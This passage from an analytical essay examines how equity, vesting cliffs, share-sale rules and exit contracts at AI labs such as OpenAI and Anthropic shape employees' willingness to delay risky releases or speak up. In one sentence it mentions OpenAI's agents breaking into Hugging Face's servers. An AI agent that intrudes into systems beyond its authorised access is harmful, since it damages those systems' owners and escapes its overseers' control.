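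These explanations are hard to separate because each gave people a reason to sign the same letter. Once hundreds of colleagues seemed ready to leave, preventing a collapse also became a reason to sign, even for someone who approved of the dismissal, as Murati and Sutskever apparently did. Comparing employees who could sell in the tender offer with recent recruits who could not might help isolate the effect of money, but more than 90% of staff signed, so any difference between the groups would probably be small.

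The later accounts also have weaknesses. DailyAI, Wccftech and Best of AI all draw on Business Insider's interviews, so they don't corroborate one another. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision in court. Murati and Sutskever had founded competitors to OpenAI by the time they testified, and Sutskever still owned a large stake in it.

### Was it a revolt against caution?

The revolt only partly fits the acceleration hypothesis, which predicts resistance to caution, because the board had dismissed a chief executive rather than ordered a pause or delayed a product. Its reasons involved honesty and management as well as safety. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of creating an environment that did not favour the development of safe AI, but Murati testified that her own complaint was about chaos, not safety.

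The most specific safety allegation was also uncertain. Musk's lawyers argued at the trial that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. Sutskever's memo had covered the dispute over that review, but he conceded in his deposition that he knew about the dispute only secondhand and did not know whether the review had taken place. If the directors had shown employees a dangerous test result and asked for three more months of work, they might have responded differently.

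Still, the revolt weakened the board's power to impose safety measures, whether or not employees opposed those measures. Any later OpenAI board that considers dismissing a chief executive over safety knows that staff forced out most of the last directors who tried.

### Did the dismissal leave OpenAI less safe?

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard, argue that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Critics of boards like OpenAI's usually worry that the directors will do too little, because a lab needs investors' money and must keep its founders and equity-paid employees happy. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* note that calls these employees "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about the social mission. They add that directors may also do too much, because investors cannot remove them and they have no financial incentive to pursue the mission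 well.

They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream company. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits, and American states sold its securities. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently. The directors' decision harmed Unilever's investors and did not end the sales.

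Fried and Reiter think something similar happened at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, the chief executive they distrusted came back, and most of them lost their seats. Sutskever, Murati and other researchers known for caution later left to start competing companies. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the attempt to increase safety seemed to have reduced it overall. Rosie Campbell, the safety employee who resigned in 2024, gave this view some support when she testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

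The departures are weaker evidence than they look. Murati said her complaint was not about safety. Sutskever said he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Jan Leike complained about computing power and priorities, and he might have lost those arguments under the old board too. To judge whether the dismissal reduced safety, one would have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the directors had done nothing and Altman had continued to run a company whose board did not believe him. Fried and Reiter don't make that comparison. They acknowledge that the directors may have acted for reasons other than safety, and say they don't know whether society is better off with such directors at OpenAI.

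OpenAI's formal safety powers have grown since 2023. As a condition of the 2025 restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required that the nonprofit's safety committee be able to halt a release, even if it would pass the company's own risk thresholds. Directors of the business must consider only the mission when they decide safety questions. These changes owe more to the attorneys general than to the old board, but they complicate the claim that safety governance simply became weaker.

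Fried and Reiter see less danger in an arrangement that lets investors remove the guardians, as a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can. Directors who feared removal might never have dismissed Altman. But investors could also use this power to protect a reckless chief executive, and it would not help persuade employees that a decision was justified. OpenAI's investors had no power to remove the directors, and the board's position became impossible because employees threatened to leave.

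Another reply is that the directors failed because they handled the dismissal badly, and that they might have kept the staff if they had explained themselves. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. He had not spoken to several of the people named in his memo, and he knew of no discussion among the directors about speaking to them. A more careful board could have interviewed those people, prepared a summary for employees, warned Microsoft earlier and lined up a permanent successor. It could also have told staff what would happen to the share sale.

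A fuller explanation also had risks. The evidence came largely from Murati, so publishing it could have exposed her, and Altman could have attacked any secondhand claims. Some employees would have put the share sale first regardless of what they read. But the board did not need to convince everyone. If a detailed account had persuaded half the signatories to wait, about 350 people would still have been threatening to leave, but the directors would have had more than 400 employees to keep the company running while they looked for a new chief executive.

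## How equity changes what staff want from a safety decision

OpenAI's employees had so many reasons to sign the 2023 letter that nobody can tell how much their shares influenced them. The effect of equity is easier to see in a hypothetical case that starts with money as the only motive and then adds others one at a time.

### Release now or wait

Suppose an employee owns $10 million of shares in a lab that has just finished a new model. The lab can release the model now or spend several months on more safety work. Waiting would let competitors catch up, which would reduce the value of her shares by 15%, to $8.5 million. If the lab releases now, there is a probability *p* that the release causes a disaster that ruins the company and makes her shares worthless. Otherwise, the shares keep their full value. For simplicity, assume that waiting eliminates the risk of disaster.

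On average, release leaves her with (1 − *p*) × $10 million, where *p* is the chance of disaster, and waiting leaves her with $8.5 million. She makes more money on average from release whenever *p* is below 15%. At a 10% chance of disaster, release is worth $9 million to her, $500,000 more than waiting.

This calculation leaves out harm to people outside the company, so the threshold is 15% whether the disaster would cost them $1 million or $100 billion. The size of her holding doesn't matter either, because someone with $100,000 in shares would face the same percentages.

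The size of the holding does matter once she cares about the harm. If she would pay $10 million to avoid having helped cause the disaster, a failed release costs her that sum as well as her shares:

*highest acceptable p = 15% × shares ÷ (shares + what she would pay to avoid the guilt)*

Her threshold falls to 7.5%. If she held only $1 million in shares, she would object to any risk above 1.4%, but with $100 million she would accept up to 13.6%. Her moral views are the same in all three cases, but they count for less as her shares grow. Based on the estimate of their combined stake, Anthropic's employees held an average of about $44 million each, though early employees probably own far more than recent ones.

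The table shows how the threshold moves when one assumption in the original example changes.

| Change to the example | She gains from release if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| The company survives a disaster, but its shares lose half their value | 30% |
| Waiting removes only half the danger | 26% |
| She would pay $10 million to avoid the guilt | 7.5% |
| Every lab waits, so her shares lose only 3% | 3% |

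A lab can harm other people and still be worth a great deal. OpenAI, for example, stayed in business after its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The employee has more reason to oppose a release that could also kill her. If she valued her own survival at $100 million, she would object to any risk of death above 1.4%. Equity therefore skews her preference most when a release endangers strangers but would leave the lab and its staff largely unharmed.

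The last row of the table matters for regulation because much of what a lab loses by waiting is its lead, which it keeps if its competitors wait too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the stakes of all three. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximised the labs' combined payoff would extend it to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

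Gan leaves outsiders' losses out of that payoff, so the labs' own financial interest is enough to justify the slower pace. The figures are illustrative and start from a very high level of danger. The model doesn't include employees, but the same logic suggests that staff who hold shares could oppose a pause at their own lab and support one that binds every lab. If the 1,000 or so lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* expected the whole industry to slow down, they may not have acted against their financial interests.

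### Options and the appetite for risk

Stock options strengthen the preference for release. If the lab's shares are worth $100 each and the employee holds options to buy 250,000 of them at $60, she would gain $40 a share, or $10 million, by exercising them today. If waiting cut the share price by 15%, to $85, her gain would fall to $25 a share, or $6.25 million. Waiting would then cost her 37.5% of her stake, so she gains from release at any chance of disaster below 37.5%.

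Her options also give her little reason to care how bad the disaster is. They pay her nothing whether the share price falls to $60 or to zero, though at $60 it might recover before they expire. A shareholder would lose $40 a share if the price fell to $60 and $100 if it fell to zero.

This effect depends on the exercise price. An early employee who can buy shares at $1 would lose about 15.2% by waiting, almost the same as a shareholder. OpenAI's newer grants are often RSUs, which behave like shares, so the distortion from options is probably larger at young start-ups than at the biggest labs.

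The best evidence that options encourage risk comes from chief executives. A simple comparison between companies would prove little, because a board that wants a bold strategy may grant more options. Shue and Townsend avoided this problem in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* by studying multi-year pay plans, in which the timing of a large new grant depends more on the plan's schedule than on what the company is about to do. A 10% increase in new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%.

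Most of that increase came from extra borrowing, which is very different from releasing a dangerous product. Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak studied product safety directly, in work that Gilroy (2015) describes in *Throwing caution to the wind*. They followed 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration from 2004 to 2011. Companies were more likely to recall products after two years in which options made up more of the chief executive's pay. Boards chose who received the options, so this is weaker evidence of causation than Shue and Townsend's. The link was also nearly absent for founders, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all helped to found their labs.

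Evidence on technical staff is more relevant. *Employee Stock Options* (Chen, 2025), a literature review for Sweden's growth policy agency, describes a study of 1,394 American high-tech companies from 1998 to 2003. Companies that gave more options to employees below executive level produced more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. The result depended mainly on how much value the options gained from a more volatile share price, and less on how much they gained from a rising one, which suggests that researchers attempted riskier projects. In most industries that is welcome, because a failed project wastes only the company's money, but some risky projects at an AI lab could also harm people outside it.

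Shares seem to discourage risk-taking. *Non-Executive Employee Ownership and Corporate Risk* (Bova, Kolev and colleagues, 2015) found that companies took less risk where ordinary employees held more stock. Earlier research had found that companies also took less risk where executives held stock, but more where executives held options.

### When shares make staff more careful

The finding about stock makes sense when the calculation includes the employee's other savings. In the original example, a certain $8.5 million is worth the same to her as an 85% chance of $10 million, but most people would prefer the certain sum. Suppose she has $1 million outside the company, and each doubling of her wealth adds the same amount to her satisfaction. Her threshold then falls from 15% to about 6%, even if she doesn't care about strangers at all.

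Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that clients with a lot of equity often ask what would happen if their fortunes changed. This worry favours caution only if staff think an accident threatens their shares more than a competitor does, because a long pause could also reduce the value of those shares.

Restrictions on selling shares also help. Suppose the release carries a 20% chance of disaster, and half of that risk falls within the first year. An employee who can sell after twelve months faces only a 10% risk to her shares, which is below her 15% threshold, so she gains financially from release. A colleague who cannot sell for four years faces almost the whole 20%, including the risk of a disaster in year three, and so gains financially from waiting.

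Equity may make ordinary employees more careful. *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* (2025) reports lower injury rates at companies that gave their ordinary staff more options. To test whether the options were the cause, the researchers used an American accounting rule that forced companies to count options as an expense. They think options helped by keeping experienced people and encouraging colleagues to cooperate. They ruled out the possibility that staff were simply reporting fewer dangers.

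The same accounting change had a different result for chief executives. Companies responded to the rule, which took effect in 2005, by granting executives far fewer options, and *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* treats this as a natural experiment. Workplace misconduct then became less frequent and less severe, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are CEOs Encouraged to Take Too Much Risk?* (2020). The researchers concluded that chief executives with options take more risks at their employees' expense.

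The two studies measure different outcomes, and a single rule changed options for executives and staff at the same time, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. But both results fit the payoff model, because ordinary employees suffer the injuries themselves, while a chief executive mostly does not. The people an AI release might harm are mostly strangers to the lab's employees, so in this respect researchers are more like the chief executives than the injured workers.

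Equity can restrain staff only if the harm also lowers the share price. A lab that leaked its customers' secrets would probably lose business quickly. But if a lab's model helped thousands of fraudsters a little, investors might never connect the damage with the company. Equity is therefore most likely to work as a safeguard against sudden, public failures that people can trace to one lab.

### The free-rider objection

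Free-riding gives economists a good reason to doubt that equity changes how an ordinary employee behaves. An employee who works harder makes all the extra effort herself but shares the benefit with every shareholder, so she may as well leave the effort to others. Chang (2001) gives the example of a business graduate who creates $1 million of value at a multibillion-dollar company and might gain less than a dollar through his options.

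Paul Oyer, the Stanford economist whose research Chang was describing, argued in *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?* (2002) that companies may grant such options to keep their employees. Share prices in an industry tend to rise when its companies are competing for workers. An employee's options therefore gain value as her outside offers improve, and the company doesn't have to renegotiate her salary.

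Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, used survey data on middle managers' pay to test whether companies grant options to motivate staff. They assumed that each company had chosen its grants sensibly, then worked out what would have to be true if motivation were the reason. Employees dislike risk, so they want extra pay for holding options instead of cash. At many companies, this extra pay was several orders of magnitude larger than the pay needed to compensate them for the additional effort the options would produce. The data fit much better with companies wanting to retain staff or attract people who were optimistic about the business. In an early draft, they wrote that options have trivial incentive effects below the top executives in any firm with about ten or more workers.

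The objection applies to safety too. If our employee's lab is worth $1 trillion, her $10 million stake is 0.001 per cent of it. A delay would cost her $1.5 million, but speaking up costs her that only if it causes the delay. An engineer with a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the decision gives up $1,500 on average by speaking up, which most people with a serious worry would accept. If she stays silent, she is more likely to be afraid of losing her job and her unvested equity than of a lower share price.

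Staff with real influence over a release stand to lose far more by objecting than most of their colleagues do. If the head of the lab's safety testing has an even chance of stopping the release, her objection costs her $750,000 on average. The share price therefore gives most staff little reason to keep quiet, but it can give a strong reason to the few whose judgement matters most.

Oyer and Schaefer conclude that options for middle managers make sense as incentives only when an employee can take actions that greatly affect the company's value, take her very little effort and are extremely hard for the company to observe. Such actions are rare in most offices, but some safety work involves them. A tester who finds a strange result can investigate it or leave it out of her report. Leaving it out takes no effort, the release may be worth billions, and her managers may never learn that she had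 a choice.

Oyer also told Chang that his argument did not cover start-ups, where he thought options were very strong incentives. Frontier labs fall between start-ups and large companies, since they employ thousands of people but can gain or lose tens of billions of dollars on the work of a small team.

### What colleagues do together

Free-riding is also less of a problem when colleagues can see one another's work. In *Incentives, Targeting, and Firm Performance*, Hochberg and Lindsey (2010) studied options for employees below executive level at large American companies from 1997 to 2004. Successful companies might simply be more generous with options, so the researchers looked at grants that seemed to follow the habits of local companies in other industries. Companies tend to copy the pay of other local employers who want the same workers, and the habits of those in other industries should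 have little to do with a company's own prospects.

Stronger incentives led to better operating performance. According to Chen, at companies that adopted option plans, return on assets (profit as a percentage of what the company owns) rose by an average of 2.59 percentage points relative to their industry. The effect was concentrated in companies with fewer employees, in those with better growth prospects, and in those that gave options to most of their staff. Hochberg and Lindsey thought this fitted theories in which workers who all hold equity cooperate and monitor one another.

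Innovations Report's *Stock Options Improve Executive Performance but Have Minimal Effect on Rank-and-File Workers* describes a study by David Aboody, Nicole Bastian Johnson and Ron Kasznik that found no evidence of such an effect for employees who weren't executives. They studied companies that had lowered the exercise price of their options after their share price fell, which should have restored the incentive to work hard. Performance did improve where executives held the options. But companies that reprice their options are usually in trouble, whereas the leading AI labs are growing very quickly and give equity widely, so Hochberg and Lindsey's results are probably the better guide.

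When staff monitor one another to protect profits, safety could improve or suffer. Team members who believe a rushed launch could ruin the company may stop a colleague from cutting corners, but if they believe a competitor is about to overtake them, they may pressure a tester who asks for another month. Some OpenAI staff said they felt pressure to sign the 2023 letter, at a time when hundreds of their colleagues were waiting to sell shares.

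### Equity and silence

The most troubling evidence concerns what employees do when they discover wrongdoing. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines American companies whose shareholders had sued them for misleading accounts. Such accounts usually make a company's shares look more valuable than they are, so an employee with options gains while the deception lasts and loses when somebody exposes it.

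Posner (2016) gives the main figures from a study of 784 cases of misreporting at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. While their accounts were misleading, the companies granted ordinary employees options over an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at companies in a control group. They had granted 2.17% before the misreporting began, and they granted 1.67% after it became public.

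Call and colleagues then compared cases in which an employee had reported the problem to regulators or the press with cases in which no employee had. Companies where nobody spoke up had been granting options over 2.44% of their shares, 78% more than the 1.37% at companies where someone did. The options that employees already held showed a similar gap, at 6.14% of shares compared with 3.47%.

These differences are large, but they don't prove that options kept employees quiet. The researchers called their evidence circumstantial because they could not observe why any employee spoke up or stayed silent. A published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, agreed and called parts of the evidence puzzling.

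An alternative explanation is that option grants could have risen during the misreporting because the shares were overpriced. Chen describes research showing that companies grant more options when their executives think the share price is too high, because they can then pay people with something worth less than it appears. A company with false accounts would have that motive even if its managers had never thought about whistleblowers. It is less clear why overpriced shares would make employees less likely to report the misreporting.

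The study is more relevant to a lab that has already hidden a dangerous test result or a serious incident than to one deciding whether to release a model. Exposing false accounts almost always lowers the share price, and revealing what the lab hid would likewise hurt everyone who owns shares. A researcher who warns her managers before a release may instead save the company from a disaster, which would benefit her fellow shareholders. Employees in the study also had less to gain from speaking up than they would today, because the US financial regulator's main whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, began only in August 2011. The programme rewards reports of securities violations, so reporting a dangerous AI model would not qualify unless the lab had also misled its investors.

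Other studies support both sides. *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that companies managed their earnings more after increasing options for ordinary employees. They did so by changing real business activities rather than accounting estimates, and the link was weaker where monitoring was more intense. But *Do non-executive employees matter in curbing corporate financial fraud?* (Wu, Cao and Zhang, 2023) found that employee share ownership plans reduced fraud in China. It compared companies before and after each adopted a plan, which tests causation better than most of this research does.

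The studies may disagree partly because they examined different types of equity. Those that link equity with dishonesty mostly concern options, while Wu and colleagues studied share ownership. If the type of equity does matter, that would be mildly reassuring for labs that now grant RSUs. But differences between countries, or between kinds of fraud, could explain the disagreement equally well.

### What staff believe and who applies

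Equity could also influence a safety decision even if everyone says what they think. The chance that a new model will cause a disaster is very uncertain, and two careful people can look at the same test results and estimate it at 12% and 18%. In the original example, a shareholder with the lower estimate gains from release and one with the higher estimate gains from waiting. An employee who would like the answer to be 12% may examine the reasons for 18% a little more critically without noticing.

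Some evidence suggests that employees overvalue their equity. Chen cites a survey of 77 middle managers and 111 people about to become junior managers, who valued their options above what a standard pricing formula would give. This shows optimism about the share price, but not whether employees underestimate danger. Several Anthropic researchers, who presumably own a good deal of stock, publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning in 2026. A lab could investigate whether equity affects risk estimates by comparing the estimates of people who do similar work but joined at very different valuations.

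Optimism also affects who takes the job. Oyer and Schaefer calculated that a somewhat cautious employee who expected her company's shares to rise by about 25% a year would prefer a typical package of salary and options to a cash salary that cost her employer the same. Someone with lower expectations would prefer the cash. In a laboratory experiment that Chen describes, participants chose between a fixed wage and share-linked pay of equal expected value. The more optimistic people tended to choose the share-linked pay, even after the researchers controlled for risk tolerance. They then performed better on difficult tasks, which gives employers good reason to hire them.

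How much applicants value an AI lab's shares depends partly on their views about safety and regulation. Suppose a lab offers two equally able applicants $1.5 million a year in shares on top of their salaries. One thinks there is a 5% chance that an accident or a government ban will make the shares worthless, so she values them at about $1.43 million. The other puts the chance at 30% and values them at $1.05 million. The same offer is therefore worth $375,000 a year less to the more worried applicant. Over time, the lab will probably recruit more people who expect things to go well, even if interviewers never ask about safety. Some worried researchers will still join because they want to reduce the danger from inside.

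Axios reported, citing a single unnamed source, that Dario Amodei worries about recruits who come to Anthropic for the money. The source gave no figures and did not say whether such recruits behaved differently once they arrived. An executive recruiter told Axios that researchers move partly out of "some ego about changing the world". So a researcher who doesn't care about money might still prefer speed, if she wants her lab to be the one that builds the most powerful systems.

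Still, the economics make Amodei's worry plausible. A researcher who believes in a lab's mission might join for $1 million a year, while an equally skilled one who doesn't care about it might want $3 million. At $1 million, the lab attracts only the first kind. If competition forces it to offer everyone $3 million, both apply, and the second kind has good reason to sound committed in the interview. The believers stay but become a smaller share of the staff, and managers may not find out who the believers are until a safety decision threatens the share price.

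## What vesting and exit contracts cost those who leave or speak

A researcher who objects to a safety decision may find it hard to resign even if she doesn't care how the decision affects the share price. She would lose her unvested equity, which is worth more the faster her lab has grown.

### How growth raises the price of leaving

Suppose a researcher's grant is worth $1 million when she joins and vests evenly over four years. After one year she has earned a quarter of it. If the share price has not changed, she forfeits $750,000 by resigning. If the price has risen fivefold, the whole grant is worth $5 million, so she keeps $1.25 million and forfeits $3.75 million:

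*$1 million × 5 × ¾ = $3.75 million*

OpenAI's valuation rose by slightly more than that between late 2024 and the spring of 2026, though its share price will have risen less. The researcher's view of her lab's safety record may not have changed in the past year, but she now gives up $3 million more if she leaves over it for a job that doesn't replace her shares.

The cost of leaving normally falls as a grant vests, but a fast-rising share price can offset this. If a researcher's $1 million grant vested evenly over four years and the share price doubled every year, she would forfeit $1 million by leaving on her first day, $1.5 million after one year and $2 million after two. After three years, she would still forfeit $2 million, even though only a quarter of the grant would be left to vest. A colleague who joined at that point with a new $1 million grant would have half as much to lose and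 would probably know much less about the lab's safety problems.

A lab's growth also raises the value of the shares a departing researcher keeps. Someone with a few million dollars in shares can more easily afford to work for a charity, but only if she can sell them. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 in vested shares that he could not sell until some time after the company's stock market listing. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that the shares were a huge proportion of his net worth and that he worried they might lose half their value.

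### Shorter cliffs

A cliff makes the timing of a resignation very important in the first year. The table shows how much of the $1 million grant a researcher would keep under different cliffs, assuming a constant share price and monthly vesting after the cliff.

| She leaves after | Twelve-month cliff | Six-month cliff | No cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $0 | $0 | $83,000 |
| 8 months | $0 | $167,000 | $167,000 |
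| 11 months | $0 | $229,000 | $229,000 |
| 12 months | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

Under the traditional twelve-month cliff, an employee who discovers a problem in month eleven would lose $250,000 in equity if she quit over it or if her manager dismissed her for raising it. This gives her a financial incentive to say nothing for a few weeks, until the equity vests.

Labs have shortened their vesting cliffs to attract recruits. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was ending the cliff. xAI made a similar change. Anthropic's cliff was still six months when Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. OpenAI said it wanted new employees to take risks without worrying that they might be dismissed before they received any equity (Nusca, 2025,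 *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). It was presumably thinking of risks taken on ambitious projects, but the change also protects a new employee who argues with her manager about safety.

Without a twelve-month vesting cliff, employees who leave in their first year can keep some equity, whatever their reason for leaving. Ho had been at OpenAI for only eight months when he left to start a company that would sell training data to the frontier labs. Under a twelve-month cliff, he would have left with no vested equity.

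Thinking Machines, the start-up that Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, kept the twelve-month cliff and lost many people once they had passed it. By May 2026, 13 of its 42 founding staff had left, according to Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026). Meta hired seven of them, OpenAI five and xAI one. Some of the offers were worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. Four people familiar with the company named those offers and the end of the cliff as major factors. Kahn and Goldman suggested in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (2026) that limited computing power and unclear product plans may have contributed to an earlier group of departures. None of these explanations involves safety.

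The cliff ended while rivals were bidding heavily for the same people, so nobody can say how many would have left anyway. Some pay advisers have responded by recommending a five-year cliff. Under that schedule, an AI lab researcher who found something alarming in her fourth year would lose her entire grant if she resigned.

Removing a cliff helps people who have already passed it much less than it helps new recruits. Even without a cliff, a new recruit who leaves after eleven months forfeits $771,000 of the original $1 million. Shorter cliffs therefore give the most freedom to the newest employees, who usually have the least influence over a release.

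### How well unvested equity holds people

Research from other industries suggests that unvested equity delays departures more than it prevents them. *The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) tracked turnover at individual workplaces after companies made large option grants to ordinary employees. Turnover fell by about two percentage points a year while the options were vesting. If a company normally loses 20% of its staff each year and half the staff receive options, the recipients' turnover falls from 20% to about 16%. In the fourth year, when the options had probably vested, turnover rose, reversing 87% of the earlier reduction.

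The effect appeared only where the stock market had done well since the grant, which is when unvested options are worth keeping. This makes it more likely that the options themselves kept people from leaving, rather than that companies granted them at times when staff were likely to stay anyway. It also suggests that equity gives staff an unusually strong reason to stay at labs whose valuations have risen several times over.

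Using records of individual employees, Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026) found in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* that option holders became 88% to 239% more likely to quit shortly after their options vested. The researchers estimate that vesting had delayed these departures by three to five months. AI labs usually vest equity in small monthly or quarterly instalments after the cliff, so their staff have less reason to wait for any particular date. But even a three-month delay could mean that an employee who wanted to stop a release leaves only after it has happened.

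The clearest causal evidence concerns executives. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) studied 723 American companies that let executives' options vest early to avoid the charge for options under an accounting rule that took effect in 2005. On average, this brought vesting forward by 19 months and let a departing chief executive keep another $800,000, about a year's worth of equity pay. The deadline depended on when a company's financial year ended. Companies had fixed those dates long before the rule, so the study could use them to separate the effect of early vesting from other reasons for leaving.

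At companies that accelerated vesting for substantially more of the options, the share of chief executives who left voluntarily rose from 5% to 21.2%. Among a wider group of top executives, turnover rose from 8.8% to 21.3%. AI researchers may respond similarly, since they also have valuable skills and many job offers, though probably less strongly when a rival would replace the equity they forfeit.

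The companies that lost executives raised the pay of those who stayed by 11% on average, compared with similar companies that had lost nobody, and paid new chief executives 32% more. They had learned from the departures how much their people could earn elsewhere. This matters for the restraint hypothesis because an AI lab that loses researchers over safety could also raise pay and leave the disputed decision unchanged. If the raise came as new unvested shares, the next researcher to resign would forfeit even more.

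### OpenAI's exit contracts

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing equity that had already vested. The company's termination letter gave anyone with vested units 60 days to sign a release of claims to keep them, according to documents that Vox obtained. A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's also contained a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that former employees were not allowed to acknowledge that the agreement existed.

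OpenAI pressed departing employees to decide quickly whether to sign their exit documents, and most signed. In two cases, the documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks to review them, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He had resigned by 18 April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In a forum discussion started by the user simeon_c, he wrote that he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He estimated that the equity would have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

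Piper's first story appeared on 17 May. Sam Altman apologised the next day, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published the documents, which showed that Kwon had signed a termination letter containing the 60-day condition. They also showed that in April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity. Those papers gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel the units of employees who left or stop them selling.

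Altman may have signed the papers without reading the clauses. If so, he approved sweeping powers over his employees' savings without checking what they were. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked how the clauses had got into the papers without his knowledge.

On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, so the promise covered Kokotajlo. OpenAI also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit documents and released most former staff from theirs, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

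OpenAI's threat to cancel units, like the staff's threat to leave in 2023, worked without being carried out. A departing employee with millions of dollars at stake could not know that the company had never cancelled anyone's units. The secrecy made this worse, because outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed the exit contract. Resignations can warn the public about a lab only if those who resign are free to explain why.

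Forum members discussed how to help the next person in Kokotajlo's position. simeon_c proposed that donors reimburse part of what Kokotajlo had lost. Another user preferred to fund a lawsuit, since a court ruling could protect everyone who leaves and donors would not be covering the cost of OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI eventually backed down under pressure from the press and its own staff, but its promise does not bind other labs.

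### Control over share sales

A lab can put similar pressure on leavers without cancelling their equity. When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead warned that he would be unable to take part in future tender offers. Without access to those offers, his equity might have been useless to him for years. Even if OpenAI had excluded him, it could have truthfully said that it had never taken back vested equity.

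The ordinary rules for share sales also favoured people who stayed. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported that in at least two tender offers, current employees could sell up to $10 million each and former employees only $2 million. Former employees typically sold months later. If OpenAI held one sale a year, as it aimed to, a current employee with $12 million in vested units could sell everything in two sales, while a former employee with the same amount would need six. Until the last sale, the former employee would depend on the goodwill of a company she might want to criticise.

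OpenAI put former employees who had joined competitors in a separate group and arranged their sales directly with buyers. It said the law required it to give everyone in a tender offer the same information, which had included confidential financial data. That is a reasonable concern about people who work for a rival, but it doesn't explain the lower limit for other former employees. OpenAI also said it had offered all eligible sellers the same price, regardless of where they worked or what they had signed.

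Departing employees worried about another clause, which allowed OpenAI to buy back their units at any time for "fair market value". They had declared to the tax authorities that the units' fair market value was $0 when OpenAI granted them. OpenAI said it had never forced anyone to sell at that price.

OpenAI changed most of these rules in June 2024. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) described a new policy under which current and former employees had the same sales limit, people at competitors could take part, and OpenAI would not enforce the buy-back clause. Current staff still had priority if investors wanted fewer shares than people hoped to sell.

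That exception mattered in the next sale, in December 2024, because shareholders had $2 billion of eligible stock and SoftBank had agreed to buy only $1.6 billion. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) reports that all eligible current employees could sell up to $10 million each, while OpenAI guaranteed former employees only $2 million each. If everyone had tried to sell as much as possible, former employees would have borne the whole $400 million shortfall. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI opened its 2025 sale only to people who had spent at least two years at the company, which excluded anyone who had left sooner, whatever the reason.

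OpenAI also controlled employees' gifts of shares. Employees who wanted to donate shares to charity waited about 18 months for the company to resume its donation programme, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025). The delay frustrated would-be donors and would also have affected any safety researcher who wanted to give her shares away so that they couldn't influence her judgement.

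There is no public evidence that OpenAI excluded a critic from a share sale. But while a lab is unlisted and sets its own rules for share sales, a cautious former employee may stay silent rather than risk exclusion. A stock market listing largely removes this form of control once any lock-up has ended.

### What California law protects

California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models, has applied since January 2026. According to the text on FindLaw, it forbids labs from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers, and bans contracts that would prevent such reports. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. A contract like OpenAI's old one could not lawfully stop a safety researcher from making such a report while she worked at the lab, but it could still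 stop her from repeating her concerns to a journalist after she left.

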